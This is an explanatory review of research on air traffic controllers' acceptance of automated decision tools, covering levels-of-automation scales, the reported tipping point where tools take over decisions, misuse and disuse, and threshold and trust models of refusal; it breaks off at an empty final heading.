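# The tipping point in acceptance of automated tools, and the disuse and misuse that follow

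## Levels of automation, acceptance, disuse and misuse

A tool's level of automation is how much of a task it does and how much it leaves to the person. Acceptance is its users' willingness to work with it. In the early 2010s, studies of air traffic controllers reported that acceptance holds up to a tipping point, roughly the level at which the tool takes over decisions, and falls much more steeply above it. This matters for safety because many of these tools are meant to prevent accidents and may prevent fewer if people refuse to use them.

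What counts as automation changes over time. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American expert panel's report on air traffic control, uses the word only for functions that a human operator previously carried out, in whole or in part. Once a machine has permanently taken over a function, people stop thinking of it as automation. The panel's example is the electric starter motor in a car, which replaced the hand crank. Discussions of automation therefore tend to leave out fully automatic devices that everybody accepts, and reports that people refuse full automation may overlook them.

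### One tool, raised step by step

In its simplest form, an aid that helps a controller keep aircraft apart only shows data, such as each aircraft's identity and altitude printed beside its blip on the radar display. Even this replaced human work, because controllers once identified an aircraft by asking its pilot to turn and watching which blip changed direction.

A more capable version predicts conflicts. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to compute how soon they will come too close, and it warns the controller, who still has to work out what to do. The next version proposes a solution, such as a 20-degree left turn for one of the aircraft. At the level above that, the aid sends the instruction to the pilot after fifteen seconds unless the controller cancels it. At the highest level, it sends the instruction without giving the controller a chance to cancel it.

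The usual scale for such steps comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. People then commonly spoke of a system as either automated or not, and the two engineers proposed levels to counter that idea. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they never intended the scale as guidance for designers. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a second report from the same panel, sets out ten levels, which the table applies to the conflict aid.

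| Level | What the computer does | The conflict aid at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the decision | The controller devises a turn or climb alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every manoeuvre that would keep the pair apart |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Proposes a 20-degree left turn |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Sends the instruction after the controller clicks "yes" |
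| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Sends it after fifteen seconds unless the controller cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Sends it and displays a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Sends it and keeps a log that the controller can open |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it so decides | Sends it and displays a notice only in some cases |
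| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Manages the conflict with no part for the controller |

The first two versions of the aid, one that shows data and one that predicts conflicts, are both at level 1, the same as having neither, because the scale ranks only how the computer helps to choose and carry out an action. The panel recognized this in 1998 and added a separate scale for information, on which a tool rates higher the more it processes raw data by filtering it, combining it into something like a time to collision, or attaching an estimate of confidence. It also classified how an action is carried out separately, as either manual or automatic. At levels 2 to 4, a controller can speak the suggested instruction over the radio or send it to the aircraft by data link with a single keystroke.

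Two years later Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens turned this into the four-stage model that researchers still use. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the stages as the steps a person takes in handling information: acquiring it, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A tool can have a different level of automation at each stage. The conflict warning has a high level for acquiring and analysing, and none for deciding or acting. A data link that only transmits the turn a controller has chosen automates acting but not deciding. The first two stages make up information automation, which leaves the decision to the person. Decision automation selects an action, with or without the person's consent. The tipping-point claim is mostly about the move from information automation to decision automation.

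Level numbers differ between versions of the scale. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) presents a version for controllers with nine levels, so its top level is 9, whereas the panel's is 10. The panel also warned that its levels were qualitative and relative, and did not intend them even as a strict ranking. This complicates any attempt to measure how steeply acceptance falls from one level to the next.

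In 1997 the panel reported that controllers had generally found thirty years of new automation useful. But those tools had mostly improved the controller's information or taken over simple routines, such as handing an aircraft to the next sector, and had made few decisions. In 2014 Sheridan wrote that decision tools at levels 2 to 5 were only then appearing at controllers' workstations. Controllers had therefore hardly used automation at the levels where acceptance is supposed to fall, so their early acceptance is consistent with a tipping point but does not test the idea.

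The National Research Council panel recommended high levels of decision automation for tasks with little uncertainty or risk, such as a handoff between controllers. For riskier tasks, it advised going no higher than level 4, at which the tool suggests a single option. Instructions to aircraft are riskier because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow them wrongly. The panel set this limit for reasons of performance, since above level 4 designers would have to guard against controllers losing their vigilance, their grasp of the traffic and their manual skills. Whether controllers would want such a tool is a separate question, though both considerations suggest roughly the same limit.

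### Acceptance, trust, reliance and use

Researchers measure acceptance, the willingness to work with a tool, through surveys or by counting how often people agree with the tool's advice. Trust is the narrower belief that the tool will do its job when the person depends on it. An air traffic controller may be sure that a conflict aid is nearly always right and still not want it, because it would take away the part of the job she likes best. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the tool do the task or acting on its output.

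Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, uses a sequence from social psychology. Beliefs about a tool shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See class trust as an attitude based on beliefs, and they hold that it guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

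Reliance can also occur without willingness. Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022), in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, used a large survey of German workers to study people who take instructions from computers or production machines. A substantial part of the automation they found was at the deciding stage, while the worker carried out the action. Suppose that one such worker, a warehouse picker, dislikes the system that tells him which shelf to visit next. He goes to the shelf anyway, because that is the job. His reliance is complete and his acceptance is low, and a researcher who counted only how often he followed instructions would take him for a satisfied user. (It would be just as rash to assume that all such workers are miserable: the survey found no consistent link between the degree of automation and wellbeing.)

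Li and colleagues list agreement with a tool's advice and delegation of decisions to it among the standard behavioural measures of trust, reasoning that people who trust a system follow it more. That is reasonable when people are free to refuse, but otherwise high agreement may show only that a rule or a supervisor required it.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard definition of use, which Parasuraman and Riley gave in *Humans and Automation* (1997), is the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation by its operators, so the picker's obedience does not count as use. They concluded that even voluntary use is hard to predict because trust, workload and risk affect one another and individuals differ a great deal.

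The same paper distinguishes three problems with automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine does not do. It can promote both misuse and disuse.

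A controller might misuse the conflict aid by no longer scanning the display because the warnings have always come in time. Disuse might mean that a colleague ignores the warnings after hearing too many false ones. A manager abuses the aid by buying the level 6 version to save on staff without checking whether anyone can judge a proposed turn in fifteen seconds. Sheridan raised a similar worry about whether a controller who is called on only when trouble is near will have time to drop another task, understand the situation, decide, and reach the pilot.

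Disuse and misuse have both happened outside the control room. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit. They also cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. The paper-mill case counts as disuse only if the controllers would have helped. Switching off a bad tool is good judgement, but it can look the same as disuse to an observer.

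Lee and See relate misuse and disuse to how well people's trust in a tool matches what it can do. Trust that exceeds the tool's capability (overtrust) can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it (distrust) can lead to disuse. Low acceptance should therefore push people towards disuse and, if anything, protect them from misuse, since people who don't want a tool seem unlikely to rely on it too heavily. It is not obvious how low acceptance could cause misuse, so any claim that it does needs an explanation.

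Part of the difficulty may be the word "misuse", which some writers now apply to any use that a tool's designers did not intend. A 2026 report by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory on automation for military pilots lists misuse, disuse and over-reliance as separate risks, which would make no sense if misuse simply meant over-reliance. In the wider sense, a reluctant user could also misuse a tool, for instance by working around it.

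In the narrower sense too, people can reject one part of a system while they depend on another. Sheridan's example is the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot wanted to descend faster but chose an autopilot mode that started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and the automatic throttle then changed to a mode that does not control airspeed. None of the three people watching the instruments noticed. The aircraft slowed, sank and hit the seawall, and the accident report named reliance on automation among the causes. The pilot overrode one automatic function and over-relied on another within the same approach, but this is not an example of low acceptance, because nothing in Sheridan's account suggests that he disliked automation.

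### The claim as a chain

With these terms the claim to be tested is a sequence of causes:

level of automation → acceptance → use → safety

The strong form of the tipping-point claim is that acceptance falls much more steeply above some level of automation, people then ignore the tool, switch it off or use it wrongly, and part of the intended safety benefit is lost. Any of these steps could fail even if the others hold. Acceptance might decline gradually, or depend more on how good the tool is than on its level of automation. Where an employer makes use compulsory, as with the warehouse picker, low acceptance may change behaviour very little. And refusing a tool reduces safety only if the tool would have made things safer.

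The level of automation can also affect safety independently of acceptance. The loss of vigilance and skill that worried the National Research Council's panel could occur even among controllers who like their tools. A poor safety record for a highly automated tool is therefore weak evidence that its users rejected it, unless someone also recorded whether they were willing to work with it and what they did with it.

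## The air traffic control studies that reported a tipping point

The tipping-point claim comes mainly from one group at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Around 2010, European and American planners hoped that automation would handle much of the expected growth in air traffic. Some of the planned tools would take part in decisions. Marek Bekier, Brett Molesworth and Ann Williamson set out to find what makes controllers willing to accept such tools, and at what level of automation they would begin to resist. Bekier's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, reports three studies of these questions. Bekier and Molesworth published a fourth in 2017.

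### A survey about fictitious tools

The group began with an online survey of air traffic controllers. They invented two scenarios, each with a new automated decision-making tool, and measured how willing respondents were to accept more automation in their own jobs. They also recorded age, trust and job satisfaction, which earlier research had linked to acceptance.

These predictors explained between 4 and 7% of the variance in willingness, or how much controllers' answers differed. The correlation between predicted and actual answers is therefore only about 0.20 to 0.26 (the square roots of 0.04 and 0.07), so knowing that a controller is young, trusting and content barely improves a guess about whether she will accept the tool. Which predictors mattered also depended on what the tool was for.

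The level of automation had a clearer effect. Bekier reports a threshold in acceptance at the point where the decision passed from the controller to the tool. The group published this result in *Safety Science* in 2012 as *Tipping point*.

Bekier's summary of the thesis gives the location of the threshold but no figure for the size of the drop. Svensson and Peukert (2022), in *User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control*, also describe the *Tipping point* result only in words. They write that few respondents approved of a tool that shifted decisions away from the operator, though controllers could agree to tools that helped organise the material for a decision. That description would fit a fall in approval from 80% to 10% or from 35% to 15%.

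The location of the tipping point is also less exact than it sounds. On the ten-level scale, the controller still decides, at least formally, up to level 5, where the tool waits for approval. The tool certainly takes the decision away at level 7, and arguably at level 6, where the controller has only a limited time to veto it. The tipping point that Bekier reported therefore seems to lie within decision automation, not at its lower edge, where a tool first starts to propose actions. Svensson and Peukert cite a similar conclusion from a 2000 evaluation by Hilburn, that controllers may accept automated advice as long as they make the decisions themselves.

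Controllers' attitudes may matter more, compared with the level of automation, than the weak correlation in this survey suggests. Questionnaires measure attitudes with a good deal of noise, which lowers the share of variance that attitudes can explain. If nearly everyone refuses a tool, there is also little variation to explain. And nobody has experience of a fictitious tool, so any trust that respondents felt must have come from other systems or from the description they were given. Trust in a tool that a controller has used for a year might predict acceptance much better.

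### Interviews with twenty controllers

Since the usual predictors had explained so little, the group looked for others by interviewing controllers. For *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology* (2011), Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson interviewed 20 volunteers, 16 of them men, who had worked as controllers for about 15 years on average. All worked for one provider in central Europe, which the group chose because it already used automation and had en route, approach and tower controllers on the same site. Each interview took about half an hour and covered six open questions.

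The first of these concerned motivation. Controllers named 39 things that motivated them. Fifteen were some kind of radar work, including six mentions of detecting and resolving conflicts, and nine were the challenge of the job. When asked about the negative side, they gave 24 answers, of which nine were "no traffic" and six were that nothing was negative. (The percentages in the paper are shares of answers, not of people. Its statement that a quarter of participants could name nothing negative is therefore wrong, since six out of 20 participants is 30%.) The task they most often called important was keeping aircraft safely apart.

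Three questions dealt with tools. The group sorted the words controllers used into three categories: user-friendliness (the design of the interface), functionality (whether a tool served its purpose) and quality (such as accuracy, robustness and false alarms). Two industry specialists coded the same words independently, and agreement among the three raters was 96%.

| Category | Liked in current tools (43 answers) | Disliked in current tools (31 answers) | Would insist on in a new tool (51 answers) |
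|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 37.2% | 45.1% | 52.9% |
| Functionality | 58.1% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| Quality | 4.7% | 19.4% | 25.5% |

Only two of the 43 favourable answers concerned quality. Bekier and colleagues suggest that controllers take stable and accurate software almost for granted, and that they dislike a tool mainly when operating it distracts them from the traffic.

The group concluded that controllers want automation to remove boring and standardised tasks so they can concentrate on detecting and resolving conflicts. An employer would therefore meet less resistance by automating flight data, routine coordination or handoffs between sectors than by automating conflict resolution. This is plausible, but the group inferred much of it. None of the six questions asked whether controllers would object to a tool that resolved conflicts for them, and only two answers listed monotonous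 or repetitive tasks as a negative part of the job. The most common complaint was a lack of traffic, and a tool that takes over routine work could leave controllers with even less to do on a quiet shift.

The last question was whether automation could already perform the core tasks that the controller had named better than a human could. All 20 said no. The authors concede that the wording was leading and the result somewhat predictable. The question is also a weak measure of acceptance because it concerns what machines can do, not what controllers would accept. A controller who would gladly let a capable machine resolve conflicts could still have answered "no" in 2011, and may well have been right. The bar was also high, since people accept plenty of tools that perform a task no better than they do, just to save effort. The unanimous answer is probably the least useful number in the paper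 for locating a tipping point.

### The same break among people who were not controllers

In the third study, Bekier tested people who were not air traffic controllers under various levels of automation. One aim was to find out whether user-friendliness, functionality and quality, which had come up often in the interviews, would predict acceptance. They predicted very little of it. This may mean outsiders care about different things from controllers, or that the features people mention when they talk about tools are a poor guide to which tools they will accept.

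The other aim was to see whether the tipping point would appear again, and it did, at the same level as among the controllers.

Controllers and people who do not work as controllers stopped accepting automation at the same level, which suggests a more general reluctance to hand over decisions. This may be a matter of autonomy, which is discussed in a later section. If controllers rejected decision tools only because the tools would take away work they enjoy or threaten their jobs, people without such work or jobs should have stopped at a different level, or not at all.

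The method might also have produced the match between the two samples. Any description of rising levels of automation must at some point switch from a system that advises to one that decides, and a sharp change in wording can produce a sharp change in answers. Two samples given similar descriptions would then show the same break, whatever their members thought about automation. Researchers could check this by rewording the levels or by adding intermediate ones, such as a tool that acts after a delay of ten seconds, thirty seconds or two minutes. If acceptance fell in small steps across the added levels, the gaps between the original descriptions would explain much of the break. Outsiders may also have answered as passengers, who have their own reasons for wanting a human to decide.

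### An experiment that lowered the tipping point

Bekier and Molesworth next asked whether the point at which people reject automation is constant or an experimenter can move it. They trained forty participants on a computer-based air traffic control program and gave each two exercises, one with automation and one without. They varied the order across participants so that practice or tiredness would not favour one condition.

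After working with automation, participants became less willing to accept its higher levels. Their tipping point had moved down.

A single exercise shifted the tipping point, so it can hardly be a fixed property of a person or a profession. The answers changed while the descriptions of the levels presumably stayed the same, which also weakens the idea that wording alone explains the tipping point. Wording could still account for the shape of the drop in acceptance, even if experience affects the level at which it occurs.

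In this experiment, acceptance fell after participants first used the automation, contrary to the expectation that resistance fades as people get used to a tool. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, a thesis on controllers' acceptance of automated advice, points out that operators may come to trust a system only by using it, yet be unwilling to trust one they have not used. On that view, a first exposure should increase acceptance. The participants may have noticed faults in the automation, found the assisted exercise less interesting, or understood for the first time what they would lose at a higher level of automation. The fall in acceptance does not distinguish between these reasons, which matters because a better tool would fix the first problem but might aggravate the others.

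The participants had also just learned the task, and they used the automation for only one exercise. Months of daily use might have a different effect, and some users of AI software grant it more autonomy as they gain experience, as a later section describes. The experiment shows that exposure can lower acceptance, but it is weak evidence that exposure usually does so in working controllers.

### From stated refusal to conduct at work

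The controllers in the first survey were judging tools that did not exist, and tools of that kind are still not in service. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), written partly by staff of the British air traffic control provider NATS, reports that no system anywhere automates controllers' decision-making. The nearest is ARGOS, a prototype that Eurocontrol is developing but has not put into operation. Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, reported in September that the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said AI would enter the national airspace gradually, under human oversight, and would assist controllers without replacing them. Without such a tool in service, nobody has been able to compare the refusals in the survey with what controllers do when one arrives.

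A respondent who reads about an imaginary tool has to guess how often it makes mistakes, who takes the blame for them, and how many colleagues will keep their jobs. Controllers may guess pessimistically. In *The future of Air Traffic Management*, the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) complains that its members have heard promises of new working tools for decades, and that the tools seldom lived up to those promises. This is a professional body's position, not a survey result, but it suggests what a controller might picture on reading that a new system will make decisions.

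If so, a steep drop in acceptance could reflect the tool's expected quality as much as the level of automation itself. A controller can catch a bad suggestion from a tool that only advises, with some lost time and annoyance, but when the tool acts alone, the same error reaches the aircraft. A controller who expects one bad instruction in a hundred could reasonably accept the advisory version and refuse the automatic one without objecting in principle to automated decisions. To separate these motives, a survey would have to state how reliable the tool is and vary that figure independently of the level of automation, and respondents would have to believe the figure.

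Answers to a questionnaire can also differ from behaviour. In a simulator study that Westin describes, 16 controllers accepted 76.2% of a tool's proposals when it secretly replayed their own earlier solutions, and 56.6% when it replayed a colleague's. The controllers could reject any proposal, so the study did not test a tool that takes the decision away from them. They still followed advice from decision automation more often than not, even when it differed from what they would have done.

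Once a tool is in operational use, controllers may have no choice about using it. For *The Influence Automation is having on Air Traffic Control*, Pybus (2022), a manager at NATS, interviewed controllers there about Time Based Separation, which spaces arriving aircraft by time instead of distance. The system challenged established ideas of how to provide a safe service, and the controllers had to use it. Pybus drew attention to the emotional side of such changes. In a workplace like this, low acceptance might show up as resentment or grudging compliance long before anyone switched the tool off.

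Another problem with the inference is that the step that takes the decision away from controllers also takes away the part of the job that the interviewees found most motivating. Acceptance could drop at that step because people dislike losing decisions in general, or because controllers dislike losing this one. A fair test would fully automate a dull decision and see whether people objected.

Some evidence of this kind exists. By 1997, controllers had generally found automated handoffs between sectors useful. In Svensson and Peukert's study, several Swedish controllers asked for help with inbound clearances, which they must give every arriving aircraft. One wanted to concentrate on complex work while "letting the system handle routine stuff, like giving inbound clearance". If the system issued the clearance by itself, that would be a high level of automation for an instruction to an aircraft.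 Svensson and Peukert also take *Tipping point* to mean that controllers' willingness to accept automation depends on the task and the automation's purpose.

Bekier's non-controllers had no favourite part of the job to lose, yet their acceptance stopped at the same level of automation. This suggests that losing a favourite task is not the whole explanation. Probably both losses matter, and the tipping point is higher for dull tasks than for interesting ones. If so, no single level on the scale marks the limit of what controllers will accept.

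### Later surveys

The most recent large survey covers aviation professionals in general. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) presents its results for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Respondents rated how comfortable they were with eight hypothetical uses of AI, how much they trusted them and how acceptable they found them. According to Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics*, acceptance averaged 4.4 out of 7, and two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one use. Their main concerns included the limits of AI performance, accountability, safety risks and the loss of skills.

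The two-thirds figure is compatible with most people accepting most of the scenarios, because each respondent had eight chances to decline. If every respondent had a one-in-eight chance of declining any given scenario, independently of the others, about 66% would decline at least one. Real answers are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. An average across all eight scenarios could hide either a steep drop between two of them or a gentle decline across the whole set.

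Three years earlier, Langford, Kille and colleagues (2022), in *In automation we trust*, surveyed current and former Australian controllers online. Respondents were more likely to accept tools that assisted them than tools that took over their decisions and authority. This supports the direction of Bekier's result and comes from other researchers. It is weaker evidence for a threshold, because a steady decline in acceptance would also make the tools that take over decisions less popular than those that assist. Distinguishing a sharp drop from a steady decline requires measurements at several levels of automation and a suitable statistical test, which the next section discusses.

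The Australian controllers saw three main safety risks in moving to more automation: poor understanding of the new system or too little training in it, the decay of skills, and the changing role of the controller. They had mixed views of the electronic strips that hold flight information. The strips helped or harmed controllers' awareness of the traffic, depending on their role.

Swedish controllers also worried about safety. Svensson and Peukert collected questionnaires from 113 licensed controllers with an average of 21 years' experience and held nine workshops with 35 controllers. On five-point scales, respondents rated air traffic control as it was and as they expected it to become. They expected more automation, a higher workload, less safety and less situation awareness, which is a controller's grasp of what the traffic is doing and will do next. The expected fall in safety was large,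 at about 1.1 standard deviations of the individual differences between the two ratings, compared with about 0.5 for the expected rise in workload.

These controllers credited conflict-detection tools with saving time and improving safety, and one said that current tools appealed because "you are still the one who makes the final decision". But they feared becoming a backup, called on to take over a larger and more complex flow of traffic when the system failed. The questionnaire had no questions about whether respondents would accept or refuse tools at successive levels, so it cannot confirm a tipping point. Their answers do suggest that refusal reflects a judgement about safety more than an attachment to enjoyable work. If that judgement is correct, refusing a tool that would make the controller a backup gives up no safety benefit and would not count as disuse.

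In an earlier Swedish questionnaire, reported in *Automation, teamwork, and the feared loss of safety* (Svensson, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021), controllers expected safety to increase along with automation as long as the automation worked as expected. Svensson and Peukert, however, cite the survey as showing that controllers expected safety to decrease. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a controller can believe that good automation would improve safety and also doubt that the automation she gets will be good. Surveys of acceptance have the same ambiguity unless they specify whether respondents should imagine good automation or the automation they expect to get.

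The 2021 survey also suggests that controllers value adaptability in an automated teammate. *How increasing levels of automation impact air traffic controllers* (Aviation Today, 2022) reports a similar conclusion from Rieth and colleagues, who found that adaptable automation, whose level the user can change during the task, could make a system more human-centred without harming controllers' performance or workload. It is not obvious where such a tool belongs on a scale of fixed levels. A controller might let it handle conflicts during a busy hour and take the decisions back when traffic thins out, so the highest level she says she would accept could depend on when in the shift a researcher asks her.

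## How to tell a tipping point from a gradual decline

In the controller surveys, acceptance dropped sharply at the step where the tool takes over the decision, which could happen for several reasons. People may happen to have similar limits on how much automation they accept. They may copy colleagues who refuse the tool. Or trust and use may reinforce each other, so that someone who stops using a tool finds no reason to start again. Each process would produce a different pattern in the data.

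### Personal limits

Suppose that each person accepts automation up to some limit and refuses anything above it. If F(L) is the share of people whose limit lies below level L, acceptance at that level is the remaining share:

A(L) = 1 − F(L)

How steeply acceptance falls then depends on how much the limits vary from person to person. A convenient distribution for the limits is the logistic, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal. It gives

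A(L) = 1 / (1 + e^((L − m)/s))

where m is the mean limit and s measures the spread (the standard deviation is about 1.8 times s). Take a mean limit of 6.5, between a tool that gives the person time to veto and one that acts first and informs her afterwards. With a spread of 0.3, acceptance falls from 84% at level 6 to 16% at level 7. With a spread of 1.5, it falls only from 58% to 42%.

| Level | Similar limits (s = 0.3) | Varied limits (s = 1.5) | Two camps |
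|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 58% |
| 6 | 84% | 58% | 50% |
| 7 | 16% | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 1% | 27% | 42% |
| 9 | 0% | 16% | 8% |

The last column shows a hypothetical group in which half the people have limits around 4.5 and half around 8.5, with a spread of 0.3 in each half. The mean limit is still 6.5, but almost nobody's answer changes between levels 6 and 7.

Everyone in this table has a hard limit, and the decline in the middle column is smooth because people's limits differ. The same rule can therefore produce a sudden drop or a gradual decline, depending on the spread of the limits, s, and no particular value of s separates the two. At its steepest point, acceptance falls by 1/(4s) per level, which is about 83 percentage points for a spread of 0.3 and 17 points for a spread of 1.5. A reader would learn more from an estimate of the spread than from the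 statement that a tipping point exists.

If personal limits explain a drop in acceptance, a person who answers for every level should say yes up to some point and no from there on. That point should stay the same whether the researcher goes up or down the levels, and regardless of what she hears about her colleagues, though experience may still shift it. The lower tipping point that Bekier and Molesworth found after one exercise with automation would be a fall in m, and it gives no information about s.

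### Copying colleagues

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyses choices that depend on how many other people have already made them. Its main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, but the model applies equally well to 100 controllers who might refuse a new tool.

Each controller has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must refuse to use the tool before she does. Among 100 controllers, one has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The controller with threshold 0 refuses first. Her refusal leads the colleague with threshold 1 to refuse, their two refusals lead the colleague with threshold 2 to refuse, and so on until all 100 have refused. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the controller with threshold 1, the first controller still refuses, but the other 99 go on using the tool because each of them needs at least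 two refusals.

A manager who compared these two groups would probably conclude that one hated the tool and the other liked it, although the only difference between them is one step in one person's threshold. Granovetter warns against inferring the dispositions of a group's members from the group's behaviour in this way.

To calculate the outcome for any group, let r(t) be the share who have refused after t rounds, and G(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

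r(t + 1) = G(r(t))

and the process stops when G(r) = r. Granovetter worked this out for 100 people with normally distributed thresholds and a mean of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of participants climbs slowly to about six. Just beyond that value it jumps to nearly 100.

Granovetter's model doesn't include levels of automation, but a higher level could plausibly make each controller slightly more willing to join a refusal. If the standard deviation stays at 12.2 and the mean threshold falls from 26 at one level of automation to 24 at the next level up, the number of refusals given by the formula rises from about three out of 100 to practically 100. Copying can thus turn a slight change in individual attitudes into an abrupt change in how many refuse, even in a group whose members differ a great deal.

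Large differences between similar workplaces would be one sign of copying. Granovetter calculated what happens when groups of 100 are drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. A group that matched the population exactly would end with everyone taking part, but in just over half of the random groups, at most one person acts. Control centres with the same tool and similar staff could therefore end up with very different levels of acceptance. Researchers could also test for copying directly by telling some respondents that many colleagues have refused the tool and checking whether their answers change.

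Simultaneous refusals would not be enough to show a tipping point. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street all open their umbrellas because it has started to rain. Similarly, if forty controllers abandon a tool on the morning it crashes, they may be reacting to the crash and not to one another. Granovetter considers his threshold model in effect falsified where hardly anyone's choice depends on other people's.

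The outcome in a real group probably depends less on the group's exact make-up than it does in his example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated the same process but let people occasionally act against their thresholds. A little randomness reduced this dependence, because someone who acts by chance can fill a gap that would have stopped the chain. A controller who refuses to use the tool on a bad day might fill such a gap.

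### Trust and use

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models how an operator switches between automatic and manual control. Decision field theory, which comes from psychology, describes how a preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to settle a choice.

In the model, the operator has a belief about how capable the automation is and another about how capable she is herself. These beliefs gradually change her trust and her self-confidence:

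new trust = (1 − k) × old trust + k × current belief + random variation

Self-confidence follows the same rule. Gao and Lee set k to 0.5, so half of the old trust carries over at each step. The operator's preference for automation is her trust minus her self-confidence. If she is using the automation, she switches to manual control when her preference falls below −θ, and switches back only when it rises above +θ. Between these thresholds, she stays in her current mode.

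In a made-up example, a controller's preference for using a tool falls by 0.1 with each level of automation, from 0.3 at level 4 to −0.3 at level 10, and θ is 0.27, the value that Gao and Lee used. As her employer raises the level, she keeps using the tool through level 9 and gives it up at level 10. When the employer lowers the level again, she does not return to the tool until level 4. From level 5 to level 9, whether she uses the tool depends on whether she was already using it, so a survey at a single moment could not find her limit.

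The model's data came from an experiment by See in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. They could choose automatic or manual control at any time during four-minute trials, while faults affected one or the other. They tended to use automation for either all of a trial or none of it. In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators switched constantly when θ was 0 and never changed their first choice when it was 0.7. With a θ of 0.27, the model accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance in the four experimental conditions.

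The good fit is only modest support for the model, because Gao and Lee chose some of its parameters by searching for values that fitted the same data. They also acknowledge that many systems offer more than a choice between automatic and manual control, and that a single number is a crude measure of what automation can do.

Under the model, a refusal might last longer at high levels of automation because an operator who switches off a tool that carries out actions can no longer see how well it would have done. A controller who ignores a conflict warning can still see whether it was right. Gao and Lee simulated both situations and found that, after a fault ended, the simulated operators returned sooner to automation they could judge without using it. Disuse of information automation may therefore correct itself, while disuse of a tool that acts may persist after the tool has improved. Disuse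 of a level 4 aid may also correct itself if the aid keeps displaying its suggestions, even though it is decision automation.

To detect this process, researchers would have to raise the level and then lower it for the same people. If those people stop using the tool at one level and start again only at a much lower one, fixed personal limits cannot be the whole explanation.

Similar personal limits among respondents, or the wording of the descriptions, would explain the break in Bekier's first survey more simply than copying or this feedback. Copying and feedback can't easily explain it because the tools were fictitious, so no colleague had refused them and no respondent had used them. Both matter more once a tool is in service, and they could make refusal more or less widespread than a survey would predict.

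### A critical level of trust

Some researchers define the threshold by users' trust rather than by the level of automation. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, call the point or interval at which users begin to refuse automation the "critical trust level". They draw on work by Marsh and Dibben, who use "untrust" to mean having some trust in a system but too little to cooperate with it. A small loss of trust near the critical level would lead a user to refuse automation, while the same loss far above it would have no visible effect.

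Halvachi and colleagues ran an online experiment with a simulated smart home. At level 0 the house only carried out commands. At level 1 it also offered information or suggestions, at level 2 it asked for approval before acting, and at level 3 it acted without asking or telling the user. The researchers also varied how often the house intervened and how much it worked against the user, for instance by turning off lights the user had just turned on. The experiment had 16 versions in total. The researchers collected 324 responses and analysed the 128 that remained after they discarded careless and otherwise invalid ones, an average of eight per version.

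Mean acceptance was 3.93 at level 0, 3.75 at level 1, 4.43 at level 2 and 3.89 at level 3. The fall of about half a point when the house no longer needed the user's approval resembles the controllers' tipping point. But level 3 was about as acceptable as no automation, and slightly more acceptable than suggestions. This pattern does not fit A(L) = 1 − F(L), because under that formula nobody who refuses one level will accept a higher one. Level 3 also removed both the approval step and the notification, so it is impossible to tell from the experiment which loss mattered.

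Conflicts with the user reduced acceptance, and the size of the effect depended on the level of automation, though this interaction was only just significant (p = 0.047). How often the house intervened made no significant difference on its own. Halvachi and colleagues conclude that conflicts do more damage at higher levels, but their comparisons of trust don't fully fit this conclusion. Even when conflicts were frequent, participants trusted the house more at level 3 than at level 1, and trust did not differ significantly between levels 2 and 3.

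Trust and acceptance had a correlation of 0.57, so trust accounted for about a third of the variance in acceptance. Halvachi and colleagues do not estimate the critical trust level. Such a level would appear as a sharp change in acceptance within a narrow range of trust, which a correlation can't show because it measures how closely the data follow a straight line.

Gao and Lee's simulations contain such a change, but it depends on trust relative to self-confidence. Their fitted curve puts the probability of using automation at about 11% when trust is 0.5 below self-confidence and about 95% when it is 0.5 above. If this is right, no single critical level of trust applies to everyone. An experienced controller who is confident in their own skill could refuse a tool that a less confident novice with the same trust would use.

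### What a survey would have to measure

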